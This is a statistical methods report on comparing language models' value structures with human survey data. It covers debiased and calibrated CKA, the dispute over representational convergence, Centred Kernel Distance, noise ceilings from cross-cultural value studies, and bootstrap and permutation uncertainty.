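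Debiased CKA equals the ordinary RSA score with correlation distance if researchers centre each person's answers and the values have equal variances. Every row of the correlation matrix then has the same total, so the adjustment subtracts the average correlation from every entry, and debiased CKA becomes the Pearson correlation between the two lists of correlations. In the ten-value example with correlations of about .25, ordinary CKA equals .71 plus .29 times the RSA score. Both results are this report's own. An RSA score of .50 and a CKA of .86 would describe the same match, though readers would probably find the CKA much more impressive.

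A different bias arises when the features are only a sample, as when an experiment records only some of a brain's neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, note that the usual corrections account for the limited number of inputs but not for the limited number of neurons. Comparing a neuron with itself inflates the terms in the denominator, so the corrected score is too low. Their estimator avoids this bias by skipping those comparisons.

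In a value survey, the respondents take the place of the neurons, and they are nearly always a sample. On the same assumptions as before, two samples of 100 people from one population would have a debiased CKA of about .85 on average, even though their true structures are identical. With 1,000 people in each sample, it would be about .98. A language model's features need not be sampled, because a researcher with access to the model can read all of them.

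### A single input can decide the score

Similarities involve products of features, so an input with very large feature values can outweigh all the others. Davari and colleagues prove what happens when two systems are identical except that one input lies far away from the rest in one of them. As that input moves further out, CKA falls towards

(‖*x*‖²/average ‖*x*‖²) × √PR/(*n* − 1),

where ‖*x*‖ is the input's distance from the centre before the move.

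Suppose people and a model place ten values at equal intervals around the same circle, except that the model places the value power far outside it. Every value on the human circle is equally far from the centre and PR is 2, so the limit is √2/9, or .16. Shuffling the labels gives the same score every time, because the outlying point is always paired with a point at that same distance from the centre. A permutation test would therefore find no evidence of a match, although nine of the ten values are in the same place on both maps.

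An outlier that both systems share instead pushes CKA towards 1, however the other inputs are arranged. Researchers had used CKA to show that the later layers of very large networks are nearly interchangeable. According to Davari and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found in 2022 that a few dominant inputs had caused this similarity.

The theorem also applies to moving a whole group of inputs. For example, moving a network's representations of cat and dog pictures further apart can leave every classification unchanged but still lower its CKA with the original network. In experiments, Davari and colleagues could greatly raise or lower the CKA between networks while barely changing what the networks did.

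CKA can also miss a change that does matter. Frances Ding and colleagues removed the directions in which a network's features varied least. Inputs became much harder to classify from the features, but CKA barely fell. If a language model stores information about values in a few minor directions, CKA over all its features could miss that information too.

Correlation matrices are fairly safe from outliers of this kind, because standardising gives every value the same spread. Covariances and a model's raw features are more vulnerable. A simple check is to leave out one input at a time and see whether the score changes sharply.

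### Do larger models converge?

The most prominent dispute over CKA concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network is trained only on pictures and another only on text. To test this, they gave vision models a set of pictures and language models the matching captions. The better the language model, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

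In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons why larger models could score higher without being more alike. One is that larger models have more features, which raises the score expected by chance. In their data, the number of features ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. For unrelated random features, average CKA would be about .16 at the bottom of that range and .89 at the top.

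The other reason is that deeper models get more chances at a high score. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so researchers compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and models with 60 and 40 layers have 2,400. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average among 144 pairs and 3.5 among 2,400. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller, but it still favours deeper models.

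To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues calibrate each score against shuffled pairings. They shuffle the captions *K* times, recompute the score each time and put the *K* shuffled scores in order together with the real one. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(*K* + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles and α = .05, it is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores. The calibrated score is

*s*_cal = max((*s* − τ)/(*s*_max − τ), 0),

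where *s* is the real score and *s*_max the highest possible one, which is 1 for CKA. A raw CKA of .60 becomes .43 if the threshold is .30 and .20 if it is .50. Any score at or below the threshold becomes zero.

When the reported score is the highest across all layer pairs, every shuffle has to repeat the search for that maximum. Each shuffle applies the same new order of captions to every layer, recomputes the score for all layer pairs and records the highest. The threshold comes from these maxima. In tests on random data, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper models higher scores.

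Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from .86 before calibration to .45 after it. For a score based on Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from .89 to .39.

The result was different for neighbour overlap, which measures the share of each input's *k* nearest neighbours that the two systems have in common. Its correlation with capability stayed near .85. Its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) regardless of model width, or just under .01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, so calibration has little to remove.

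Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but show little sign of converging on overall geometry, a view they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Even among close neighbours, the models didn't agree on the distances. The conclusion about overall geometry is somewhat stronger than the numbers support, since a correlation of .45 is weaker than .86 but isn't negligible.

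### Calibrating a maximum can reverse a trend

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration could have removed the trend. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level at every pair of layers, but CKA's chance level depends on the effective dimension of each layer. When researchers calibrate the maximum over layers, the threshold follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score.

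An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. A small model's best layer has a CKA of .40 with a vision model, and the threshold is .20, so the calibrated score is (.40 − .20)/(1 − .20), or .25. A larger model's best layer has a CKA of .50, but another of its layers has a high effective dimension, which raises the threshold to .42. Its calibrated score is therefore (.50 − .42)/(1 − .42), or .14. If the best layer's own threshold were .20 in both models, calibrating only that layer would give .25 for the small model and .38 for the large one.

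Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models and 17 vision models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Range of sizes (billions of parameters) | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | .89 | −.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | .68 | −.85 |
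| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | .88 | .18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | .93 | .89 |

The threshold followed the highest chance level in all four families. The trend remained after calibration only in Pythia, where raw CKA rose by .024 with each doubling in model size and the threshold rose by only .006. Calibration changed the trends in debiased CKA and neighbour overlap by at most .06, as the theory predicts for measures with the same chance level at every layer.

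The reversal on LLaMA-1 is weak evidence because the family includes only three sizes. Three models can be ordered in six ways, so no trend among them can have an exact p-value below 1/6. The same is true of OpenLLaMA. These trends are also not directly comparable with the fall from .86 to .45, which Gröger and colleagues measured against capability across all their language models.

Shi and colleagues also calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum. They had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would then stay positive, but it was −.88, so the order of the two steps can't be the whole reason for the reversal.

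Their strongest evidence comes from fixing the layer in advance, which avoids the search. Halfway through the language models and at the last layer, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. But this depended on how the researchers prepared the features. Huh and colleagues' procedure clips extreme feature values before scaling each input to the same length. With clipping, the trends halfway through the BLOOMZ models were .70 for CKA and .84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the chance level. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −.92. Extreme feature values can apparently reverse the conclusion for both measures, so the stability of neighbour overlap under calibration doesn't make it robust in general.

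Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from .091 with 256 pictures to .0085 with 16,384, because the ten nearest pictures are closer together in a larger set and two models are less likely to share them. But as a multiple of chance, the overlap rose from about 2 to about 14.

It is therefore still unclear whether models converge globally. The raw CKA trend is poor evidence for convergence because the chance level rises with model size, and the calibrated trend is poor evidence against it. According to Gröger and colleagues, Huh and colleagues originally reported convergence on both global and local measures, whereas Shi and colleagues say the original evidence came from neighbour overlap, a local measure. If Shi and colleagues are right, that evidence still holds after calibration, and the dispute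 is about how much anyone can infer from it.

A comparison of human and model values can involve the same kind of search. Suppose a researcher compares the human value structure with each of a model's 32 layers and reports the best match. If the layers were independent, there would be an 81% chance that at least one passed a test at the 5% level even if no layer truly matched. Trying several prompts and keeping the best one has the same effect. In either case, the researcher should apply each shuffle of the value labels to all the layers or prompts at once, then compare the reported score with the best score from each shuffle.

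### Centred Kernel Distance

Debiased CKA averages zero when two structures are unrelated, but it can still be biased when they are related. It divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance.

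They recommend studying a related quantity that involves no division. The squared Centred Kernel Distance (CKD) is

CKD² = *S*(*X*, *X*) + *S*(*Y*, *Y*) − 2*S*(*X*, *Y*),

where *S* is the average product of matching entries in two centred similarity tables. It equals the average squared difference between the two tables, so it is zero when they are identical. CKD² has an unbiased estimator, which leaves out every product that would compare an input or a feature with itself. Because the estimator is unbiased, it can come out slightly negative when two systems are very similar.

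The variance of this estimate is at most a constant times

CKD² × *e* + *e*², where *e* = 1/*M* + 1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂,

*M* is the number of inputs and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of features. The estimate is more precise when the systems are similar, and the complexity of the inputs doesn't affect how quickly the error shrinks. Adding only inputs or only features eventually stops reducing the error, so Xiong and colleagues advise keeping the numbers of inputs and features roughly equal. They confirmed the pattern in artificial networks and in recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys.

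Value surveys are far from that balance. With 57 items and 1,000 respondents in each group, *e* is about .020. Ten times as many respondents would lower it only to .018, while doubling the number of items would lower it to .011. This calculation assumes that the items are a random sample of all the questions a researcher could have asked. That assumption would make less sense for Schwartz's ten values, which are meant to cover the whole circle.

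If researchers have centred each person's answers and standardised the ten values, the simplest version of CKD is .95 times the root mean square difference between the 45 pairs of correlations, a measure from the previous section. A researcher who has set a margin of .10 for that difference could use a margin of .095 for CKD. However, standardising requires estimating each value's spread from the same data, so the estimator is no longer exactly unbiased.

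CKD also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two systems is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The angle whose cosine is CKA obeys it too, but those angles generally fit a map only approximately. CKD distances fit a map exactly if it has enough dimensions, so researchers can use them to place many human groups and models together. Sampling noise can make the estimated distances inconsistent with one another, but a standard matrix calculation corrects this while adding a little bias.

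CKD's main drawback is that it depends on scale. If a model's answers follow the human pattern exactly but vary twice as much, CKA is 1 while CKD is well above zero. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is better overall, and they advise using several measures together. They also warn against using a bootstrap to test whether CKD is zero, because the bootstrap becomes unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero. They suggest a permutation test instead.

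## What is the highest score a model could reach?

A language model that reproduced the human value structure exactly would still score below 1, because researchers know the human structure only from samples of people. The noise ceiling is an estimate of that score. For maps of 19 values, data from 49 cultural groups suggest a ceiling of about .95 for comparing one group with the average of all 49, and about .90 for comparing two groups. A model with a Procrustes correlation of .60 would score well above chance but far below both ceilings.

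### An upper and a lower bound

In a brain-scanning experiment, each participant has their own dissimilarity matrix. Nili and colleagues define the noise ceiling as the average correlation between these matrices and the true model's matrix. Nobody knows the true model, so they calculate two bounds that its score should fall between.

For the upper bound, the researcher averages everyone's matrices and correlates the average with each person's matrix. With Pearson correlations, each person's distances must be standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before averaging. A candidate's average correlation with the participants is then proportional to Σ*cⱼz̄ⱼ*, where *c* is the candidate's standardised list of distances and *z̄* is the average of everyone's lists. This sum is largest when *c* has the same pattern as *z̄*, so no model can do better than the average matrix. The true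 model should do slightly worse, because the average contains some of the noise of the people it is compared with.

For the lower bound, the researcher correlates each person's matrix with the average of the other people's matrices. This keeps that person's noise out of the average, but an average over a limited number of people is still a noisy estimate of the true structure. The true model has no such noise, so it should score higher.

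The gap between the bounds depends on how many people took part. Suppose each person's distances are the true distances plus independent noise whose variance is *v* times that of the true distances. With *N* people, the expected scores are roughly as follows.

- Lower bound: 1/√((1 + *v*)(1 + *v*/(*N* − 1)))
- True model: 1/√(1 + *v*)
- Upper bound: √((1 + *v*/*N*)/(1 + *v*))

The table uses *v* = 1, so noise and true structure vary equally. (The formulas and figures are this report's own.)

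| People | Lower bound | True model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .50 | .71 | .87 |
| 4 | .61 | .71 | .79 |
| 12 | .68 | .71 | .74 |
| 49 | .70 | .71 | .71 |

If the best model falls below the ceiling, Nili and colleagues advise looking for a better model. If it reaches a ceiling far below 1, they advise collecting better data, because the existing data can't show what is still wrong with the model. Reaching the ceiling doesn't prove a model correct. In their simulation, the two simplified models that Spearman correlation favoured also reached it.

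Schütt and colleagues keep both bounds but interpret them differently. They treat the average matrix as a model flexible enough to fit every distance separately. The upper bound is this model's score on the data it was fitted to, and the lower bound is its score on data from people left out of the fit. This interpretation also covers models with adjustable parameters, which researchers have to fit on some items and test on others. They must then compute the ceiling on the same test items.

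A researcher might adjust a prompt until a language model's structure fits the human one on five of the ten values, test it on the other five, and then repeat the process with the two sets swapped. Each set of five has ten distances between its values, so the two tests cover only 20 of the 45 distances among all ten values. A ceiling based on all 45 could be too high or too low for those 20.

Schütt and colleagues also test whether a model falls significantly below the lower bound, allowing for variation in both people and items. If it doesn't, the model can't be rejected. As with other tests of equality, a small sample makes rejection less likely, so a claim that a model has reached the ceiling means little without the ceiling's width and height.

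### Correcting a score for noise

The attenuation formula, given earlier for noisy values, also applies to whole structures. The observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A structure's reliability is the expected correlation between two independent estimates of it. Suppose the true correlation between a human structure and a model's is .90, the human estimate has a reliability of .50, and the model's has a reliability of .95 because the researcher ran the model many times. The observed correlation will be about .90 × √(.50 × .95), or .62, and even a perfect match would raise it only to about .69.

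A model can therefore sometimes agree with a human sample better than two human samples agree with each other. If two samples each have a reliability of .80, they correlate at .80 on average, since both contain noise. A model with no noise of its own could reach √.80, or .89, with either sample. A model that scores .85 would exceed the agreement between the samples but still be below the maximum of .89.

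Researchers often divide the observed score by the ceiling to estimate the true correlation. In the first example, .62/.69 gives .90, which is correct. But the ceiling is itself an estimate. If the estimated human reliability ranges from .30 to .70, the corrected correlation ranges from 1.16, which is impossible, down to .76. These errors don't cancel out on average. If .30 and .70 were equally likely estimates of a true reliability of .50, the corrected correlation would average .96 instead of .90.

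Correcting for unreliability can make a model appear to match best in countries with the least reliable human data. Suppose a noise-free model correlates .75 with a country whose structure has a reliability of .90, and .60 with a country whose structure has a reliability of .50. The corrected scores are .79 and .85, which reverses the order, and the new order depends on how accurate the two reliabilities are. Dividing a score by its ceiling also hides how low the ceiling is. A score of .19 against a ceiling of .20 is 95% of the maximum, even though such data contain hardly any consistent structure to match.

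Ratios are even more misleading for scores with a high chance level. Centred kernel alignment between two unrelated structures of ten values can average about .71, as shown in the previous section. If the ceiling is .95, a model that scores .80 reaches 84% of the ceiling but covers only (.80 − .71)/(.95 − .71), or 38%, of the distance from chance to the ceiling. It is safer to report the raw score, the chance level and the ceiling, each with its uncertainty, than to combine them into one number.

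The reliability estimate also has to be for the structure itself. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the items for a single value are, not whether a second sample would produce the same correlations between values. With 50,000 respondents, those correlations would be very stable even for values with a low alpha.

### Which people should agree with which?

A single questionnaire respondent has no correlation matrix, because someone who fills in the PVQ-RR gets one score for power and one for achievement, and a single pair of scores can't be correlated. (Researchers can ask whether one person's ratings rise and fall around the value circle, but that describes the person's value profile.) Researchers who apply the methods for brain data to questionnaires therefore have to use groups in place of people, and the ceiling depends on which groups they compare.

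| Human comparison | Why the structures differ | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Two random halves of one sample | Sampling noise | The model matches the population behind this sample |
| A human sample of the model's size against the other people | Sampling noise, with as many people as model characters | The model's characters do as well as the same number of people |
| Two survey rounds in one country | Sampling noise, changes in fieldwork and changes over time | The model matches this country in general |
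| Two countries | All of these, plus culture, translation and recruitment | The model is as close to people as one country is to another |

The correlation between split halves is the easiest estimate to calculate, but each half has only half the respondents. If the halves correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full sample as 2*r*/(1 + *r*). For example, a correlation of .85 gives an estimated reliability of .92.

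Sample size matters more than it might seem. The next table assumes ten centred values with equal variances and correlations of about .25 in absolute value, as in the section on centred kernel alignment. It gives approximate correlations between lists of distances. (The figures are this report's own.)

| People in each sample | Agreement between two samples | Highest score for a noise-free model |
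|---|---|---|
| 50 | .74 | .86 |
| 100 | .85 | .92 |
| 200 | .92 | .96 |
| 1,000 | .98 | .99 |

Suppose a researcher compares 200 model characters with 1,000 people. The researcher can estimate a fair ceiling for the model's score by repeatedly drawing 200 of the people, correlating their value structure with that of the other 800, and averaging the correlations. In this example, the ceiling would be about .95. Two samples of 1,000 people would correlate at .98, but using that as the ceiling would penalise the model for its smaller sample.

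These ceilings and the model's own score can still be too high, because both human groups answer the same questions. Shared vocabulary in the questions, for example, would raise the ceiling, and a model that had learned only the wording could earn part of that score. Giving each group different items for the same values would remove this effect.

The European Social Survey allows a stricter comparison because it questions new respondents in many of the same countries every two years. *The structural organization of human values* (Bilsky and Janik, 2008) mapped the survey's 21 value items separately for each country in the first three rounds. It found that all three German maps, each based on about 2,700 people, fitted Schwartz's theory perfectly, although other researchers had claimed that the German data deviated considerably from the value circle. Bilsky and Janik suggest that researchers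 can ignore minor deviations in a country if they don't recur in other rounds, which is a simple way to separate noise from lasting differences.

Their result can't serve as a numerical ceiling because they judged each map by whether lines could separate the values into the predicted regions. They also started every map from the theorised circle, which could have made the rounds look more alike. They first removed people who had left more than five items blank or given the same answer to more than 16 of the 21. This cut Ireland's second-round sample from 2,286 to 1,139. Excluding careless respondents is reasonable, but it can raise human agreement, so a researcher should apply the same rule to a model's answers.

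### How closely do 49 groups agree?

Schwartz and Cieciuch provide the most useful figures for a ceiling across cultures. Their PVQ-RR samples date from 2017 to 2020 and range in size from 226 Romanians to 6,867 Americans. They centred the answers, mapped the 19 values for each group, and made a target map from all the groups' correlations, weighting each group equally. All 19 values were in the theorised order on the target map. Schwartz and Cieciuch then used Procrustes rotation to fit each group's map to the target and calculated Tucker's congruence coefficient for each of the two dimensions.

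| | Horizontal dimension: personal against social values | Vertical dimension: growth against protection |
|---|---|---|
| Average congruence, 19 values | .964 | .930 |
| Standard deviation between groups | .021 | .044 |
| Groups above .90 | 49 of 49 | 40 of 49 |
| Average congruence, ten values | .968 | .938 |
| Groups above .90, ten values | 48 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

Growth values are openness to change and self-transcendence, and protection values are conservation and self-enhancement. On the growth dimension of the 19-value maps, Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below .85. The paper's summary by country also lists Costa Rica, Indonesia, Israeli Arabs, South Korea and Turkey as below .90, which makes eight groups rather than the nine given in the text. An online supplement lists the coefficients for every group, and the coordinates of all the maps are in an open repository, so other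 researchers can apply the same procedure to a model's map.

The two averages can be turned into an approximate Procrustes ceiling. If both dimensions are equally long on both maps, the correlation across all the coordinates is the average of .964 and .930, or about .95, and the disparity is about 0.10. Each group contributed to the target, as in Nili and colleagues' upper bound, but with 49 groups this raises the correlation by only about .002. If the groups differ from the target in unrelated ways, two of them would correlate at about .95², or .90, with a disparity of about 0.20. Neighbouring countries would probably agree better than that. (These conversions are this report's own.)

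Only about 5% of unrelated maps of 19 values have a disparity below 0.80. A model with a disparity of 0.50 from the target would therefore show a highly significant match in a permutation test, but its disparity would be five times that of a typical human group.

Sampling noise doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups differ. Schwartz and Cieciuch found no effect of sample size on congruence. Romania, Estonia and Ukraine, with fewer than 230 respondents each, all scored above .90 on both dimensions, while Ecuador and the Philippines, with more than 500 each, did not. Unreliable answers may partly explain the result in the Philippines, where only 12 of the 19 values had an alpha above .60, the fewest of any group. But English-speaking Canada, Georgia and Vietnam had only 13 and still scored above .90 on both dimensions.

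Some of the differences may also come from how researchers recruited people. Most were convenience samples, some participants answered online and others on paper, and the average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa. The ceiling would probably be higher for nationally representative samples. But when the mapping program failed to run for a group, Schwartz and Cieciuch restarted it from an evenly spaced circle, which could have raised that group's congruence.

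The highest score a model could reach also depends on the questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite an analysis by Ronald Fischer of 53 samples of teachers who took the older Schwartz Value Survey. The average congruence for ten values was .525, compared with .953 for the PVQ-RR. The older survey is less reliable, with an average alpha of .61 against .76, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap, because equal noise in every value shrinks all the correlations without changing their pattern. Whatever the cause, a ceiling from one questionnaire can't be used for a model that took another.

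### A difference that follows economic development

Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures*, tested whether differences in value structure between countries were more than sampling noise. They used the Schwartz Value Survey in 38 countries, with a student sample and a teacher sample in each. Schwartz's theory described the average structure very well. Sampling noise explained some, but not all, of the deviations from that average. Students fitted the average better than teachers, and Western samples better than non-Western ones, so a ceiling based on Western students would be too high for people in general.

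The remaining deviations followed a pattern in which growth values opposed protection values more strongly in more developed countries. *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) reports correlations between growth and protection items ranging from about −.7 to −.2 across samples. Even a correlation of −.2 may not indicate a conflict, because centring alone tends to make such correlations negative.

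To avoid this problem, Strack and Dobewall analysed uncentred answers from 98 European Social Survey samples in 33 countries. They divided the variation in the 21 items among a general tendency to give similar ratings to everything, the personal–social axis, and the growth–protection axis. The growth–protection axis accounted for 22% of the variation in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008. Its share was below 5% in nine samples, all from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey or Ukraine. This share correlated .76 with an index of development. They conclude that the value circle flattens into an ellipse, or almost a line, in less developed countries, and they reject Schwartz's claim that the circle is universal.

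Earlier researchers, including Schwartz, had seen the same trend but said the circle fit only "somewhat less well" in these countries. Strack and Dobewall's percentages support a stronger description. The way people use rating scales could still explain part of the effect, because the general tendency to rate everything alike was strongest where the growth–protection axis was weakest (*r* = −.71). But if that tendency had simply hidden real differences between values, it should also have weakened the personal–social axis, and it did not.

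The later results from 49 groups don't necessarily contradict this, even though 40 of them matched the target on the growth dimension. Tucker's coefficient ignores the length of an axis when researchers calculate it one dimension at a time, so a flattened circle can still have high congruence. Suppose one country's values lie on a circle and another's lie in the same order on an ellipse that is a tenth as tall as it is wide. The congruence is 1 on both dimensions, although the Procrustes correlation across all the coordinates is only .77. Among the same 49 groups, congruence on the growth dimension correlated .48 with the United Nations' Human Development Index.

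*Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018), co-authored by Schwartz himself, reports a similar conclusion. It combined ten surveys from 104 countries to examine correlations among the four higher-order values. In most countries, values were organised mostly by the opposition between personal and social goals. The opposition between growth and protection was pronounced only in richer countries.

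Rudnev and colleagues also found that openness to change and self-transcendence, which are neighbours on the circle, tended to correlate negatively. A map doesn't show this, because it shows which correlations are higher than others but not whether they are positive. Centring may explain the negative sign, since it pulls the average correlation among four values down to about −.33, so a correlation of −.20 would still be above average.

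### The average, one country or the spread?

A pooled human structure hides these differences. If half the countries in a survey had a round structure and the other half a nearly flat one, the pooled map would be an ellipse that described neither half. A model could match that ellipse perfectly without resembling the people of any country. The pooled structure also depends on how groups are weighted. Schwartz and Cieciuch gave every group the same weight, but if they had simply pooled all respondents, the United States would have counted 30 times as much as Romania.

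Comparing a model with the average across countries is a good way to test whether it has learned what human value structures have in common. The ceiling for this test is how well each country agrees with the average of the others. With this ceiling, all cultural differences are treated as noise, even those that vary systematically with a country's development, so a model that adapted to each country could exceed it.

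The average structure already correlates at about .95 with a typical group, so a model asked to play people from a particular country could score well in almost every case by giving the same answers everywhere. To show any knowledge of Turkey, for example, it would have to match the Turkish structure better than the average of the other countries does. The ceiling for this comparison can be estimated from split halves or repeated surveys within Turkey, and with 1,000 respondents it could be close to .99.

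The spread between countries is the right standard for a claim that a model falls within the human range. The researcher scores each country against the average of the others, scores the model against the same averages, and ranks it among the countries. If the model scored below all 49 groups, a randomly chosen human group would have a 1 in 50 chance of doing the same. "Within the human range" can be a weak claim, because a model with a congruence of .85 on the growth dimension would be inside the range while outranking only three groups and scoring 1.8 standard deviations below the human average.

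A model can also be as far from the average as some countries are, but in a different direction. Countries differ mostly in the strength of the growth–protection axis. A model might keep that axis but put power next to benevolence, which no country does, and still get the same overall score as Ghana. Comparing the model with each country separately would reveal the difference. Every country has a nearest neighbour among the other 48. If the model is much farther from its nearest country than countries usually are from theirs, its structure isn't a human variant.

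## How much do scores vary with the people, items and prompts sampled?

A score for how well a model's value structure matches people's varies with the people questioned, the items used and the wording of the prompt. With a few dozen people, this variation is large enough to hide a perfect match. For models, the number of different prompts usually matters much more than the number of runs, because a thousand answers to one prompt only show how the model answers that prompt.

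### From one correlation to a whole matrix

The standard error of a correlation is its typical distance from the true value in the population. For *N* independent respondents with roughly normal scores, it is about

(1 − *r*²)/√(*N* − 1).

The table applies this to a correlation of .30 and three sample sizes from value research.

| Sample | *N* | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* | 35 | .16 | −.04 to .58 |
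| Model runs per prompt type in Rozen and colleagues | 300 | .05 | .19 to .40 |
| People in Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups | 53,472 | .004 | .29 to .31 |

With 35 people, a correlation of .30 isn't enough to show that two values are compatible at all. (The figure for 300 runs is too optimistic, because the runs aren't independent.)

Errors in the separate correlations usually lower the score when a researcher compares two whole matrices. They add variation that the other matrix doesn't share, which increases the denominator of the score but not the numerator. Suppose, as before, that ten centred values have correlations of about .25 in absolute value. Two samples of 35 people from the same population would then agree at only about .66, and a model with exactly the right structure would score about .81 against either of them. (These figures are this report's own.)

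Errors that both structures share, such as those from a badly worded item, raise the score instead.

### Why people and items both need resampling

A bootstrap over people estimates how much a score would change if other people answered the same items. It doesn't estimate how much the score would change with other items, and ignoring that variation can lead to false conclusions.

Schütt and colleagues compared two simulated models that predicted brain data equally well across 1,000 items. Each simulated experiment used only a small selection of those items, on which one model usually did slightly better by chance. Tests that resampled only the participants therefore produced false positives. Adding participants increased the false positive rate, because it made the estimate of the chance difference more precise. With 40 participants, the rate reached 60%, while for tests that also resampled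 the items it stayed below 5%.

Researchers don't need to resample items if the experiment includes every item the claim covers. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of finger movements that tested all five fingers. The same applies to Schwartz's ten values if the claim is only about those ten, but the questions that measure them are still a sample, since a researcher could have written others. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* resampled its 140 moral statements but not its 35 people, so its uncertainty estimates don't account for how other people might have answered.

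A researcher could resample the PVQ-RR's three items for each value, but three is very few. A bootstrap over *n* items captures only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the variance, or two thirds here. It draws the same item three times in one out of nine resamples. In a typical resample of all 19 values, about two would therefore depend on a single item.

### The two-factor bootstrap

The simplest way of resampling people and items together overestimates the uncertainty because, as Schütt and colleagues found, it counts measurement noise three times.

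Let *P* be the variance in the score from sampling people, *I* the variance from sampling items, and *E* the variance from measurement noise. *E* also includes any tendency of particular people to react unusually to particular items. If a researcher repeated the study with new people and new items, the score would have a variance of *P* + *I* + *E*, which is not what the bootstraps estimate.

| What the researcher resamples | Approximate variance | Example |
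|---|---|---|
| People | *P* + *E* | 7 |
| Items | *I* + *E* | 12 |
| Both | *P* + *I* + 3*E* | 22 |

Resampling people also resamples the noise in their answers, and resampling items does the same. Resampling both includes the noise in each of these ways and adds it once more through the random combinations of people and items. The correction uses all three bootstraps:

corrected variance = 2 × (people variance + item variance) − joint variance.

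In an invented example, *P* = 4, *I* = 9 and *E* = 3, in units of .0001. The corrected variance is 2 × (7 + 12) − 22 = 16, which equals *P* + *I* + *E*, so the standard error of the score is .040. The joint bootstrap alone would give .047, and resampling only people would give .026.

Because each of the three estimates is uncertain, the corrected variance could be too low or even negative. Schütt and colleagues therefore keep it between the larger of the two single-bootstrap variances and the joint-bootstrap variance. For significance tests, they use a *t*-distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the number of people or items, whichever is smaller. With ten values, a score must be 2.26 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96.

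The method was accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 items in simulated brain scans, which were generated from an image-recognition network and had a known true uncertainty. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, the corrected estimate of uncertainty was also accurate with 40 or more images, while the uncorrected estimate was much too large. With fewer than about 40 items, the bootstrap tended to overestimate the uncertainty, so it was more likely to miss a real difference than to produce a false one.

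Ten or even 19 values are well below that number. When ten values are bootstrapped, they are drawn with replacement, so some appear more than once and others are left out. Schütt and colleagues discard the distance between a value and its own copy, because it is zero in both structures and would inflate the score. On average, only 6.5 of the ten values and 18 of their 45 distances remain, so the interval is rough.

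Resampling people and recomputing the correlation matrix each time tends to lower the scores, because every resample adds a second layer of sampling error. In the earlier example with 35 people, the perfect model would score about .81 in the real sample but about .70 in the average resample. It is therefore better to take the standard error from the spread of the bootstrap scores and centre the interval on the original score.

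### Why a bootstrap fails at zero difference

A bootstrap can't test whether two structures are identical, because it treats the observed samples as the populations. Suppose two groups of 300 people come from populations with the same correlations, all near zero. Sampling error alone would make the 45 correlations typically differ by about .08 between the groups. Each bootstrap resample adds new error of the same size to that difference, so its typical difference is about .12. The bootstrap interval for the typical difference would then lie entirely above zero, even though the populations have the same correlations.

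Subtracting the expected error corrects the average of the squared difference but not its bootstrap variance. By this report's calculation, that variance is on average three times too large when the true difference is zero. Xiong and colleagues suggest a permutation test instead, which avoids this problem because shuffling respondents between the groups makes the true difference zero.

### Repeated runs are not respondents

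Repeated runs of the same prompt differ only because a language model chooses its words partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that these runs may be independent draws from the model's possible answers to that prompt, but warns that counting them as separate participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

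As an invented case, suppose a researcher writes 19 prompts, one for each of Schwartz's refined values, and collects 300 runs, about 16 per prompt. Let *b* be the share of the variance in each value's scores that lies between prompts, with the rest between runs of the same prompt. A correlation near zero is then about as precise as one from

300/(1 + 14.8*b*²)

independent respondents, where 14.8 is the average number of other runs that share a run's prompt. (The formula and figures are this report's own.)

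| Share of variance between prompts | Equivalent number of respondents | Standard error of a correlation near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | .06 |
| .50 | 64 | .13 |
| .90 | 23 | .21 |
| 1 | 19 | .24 |

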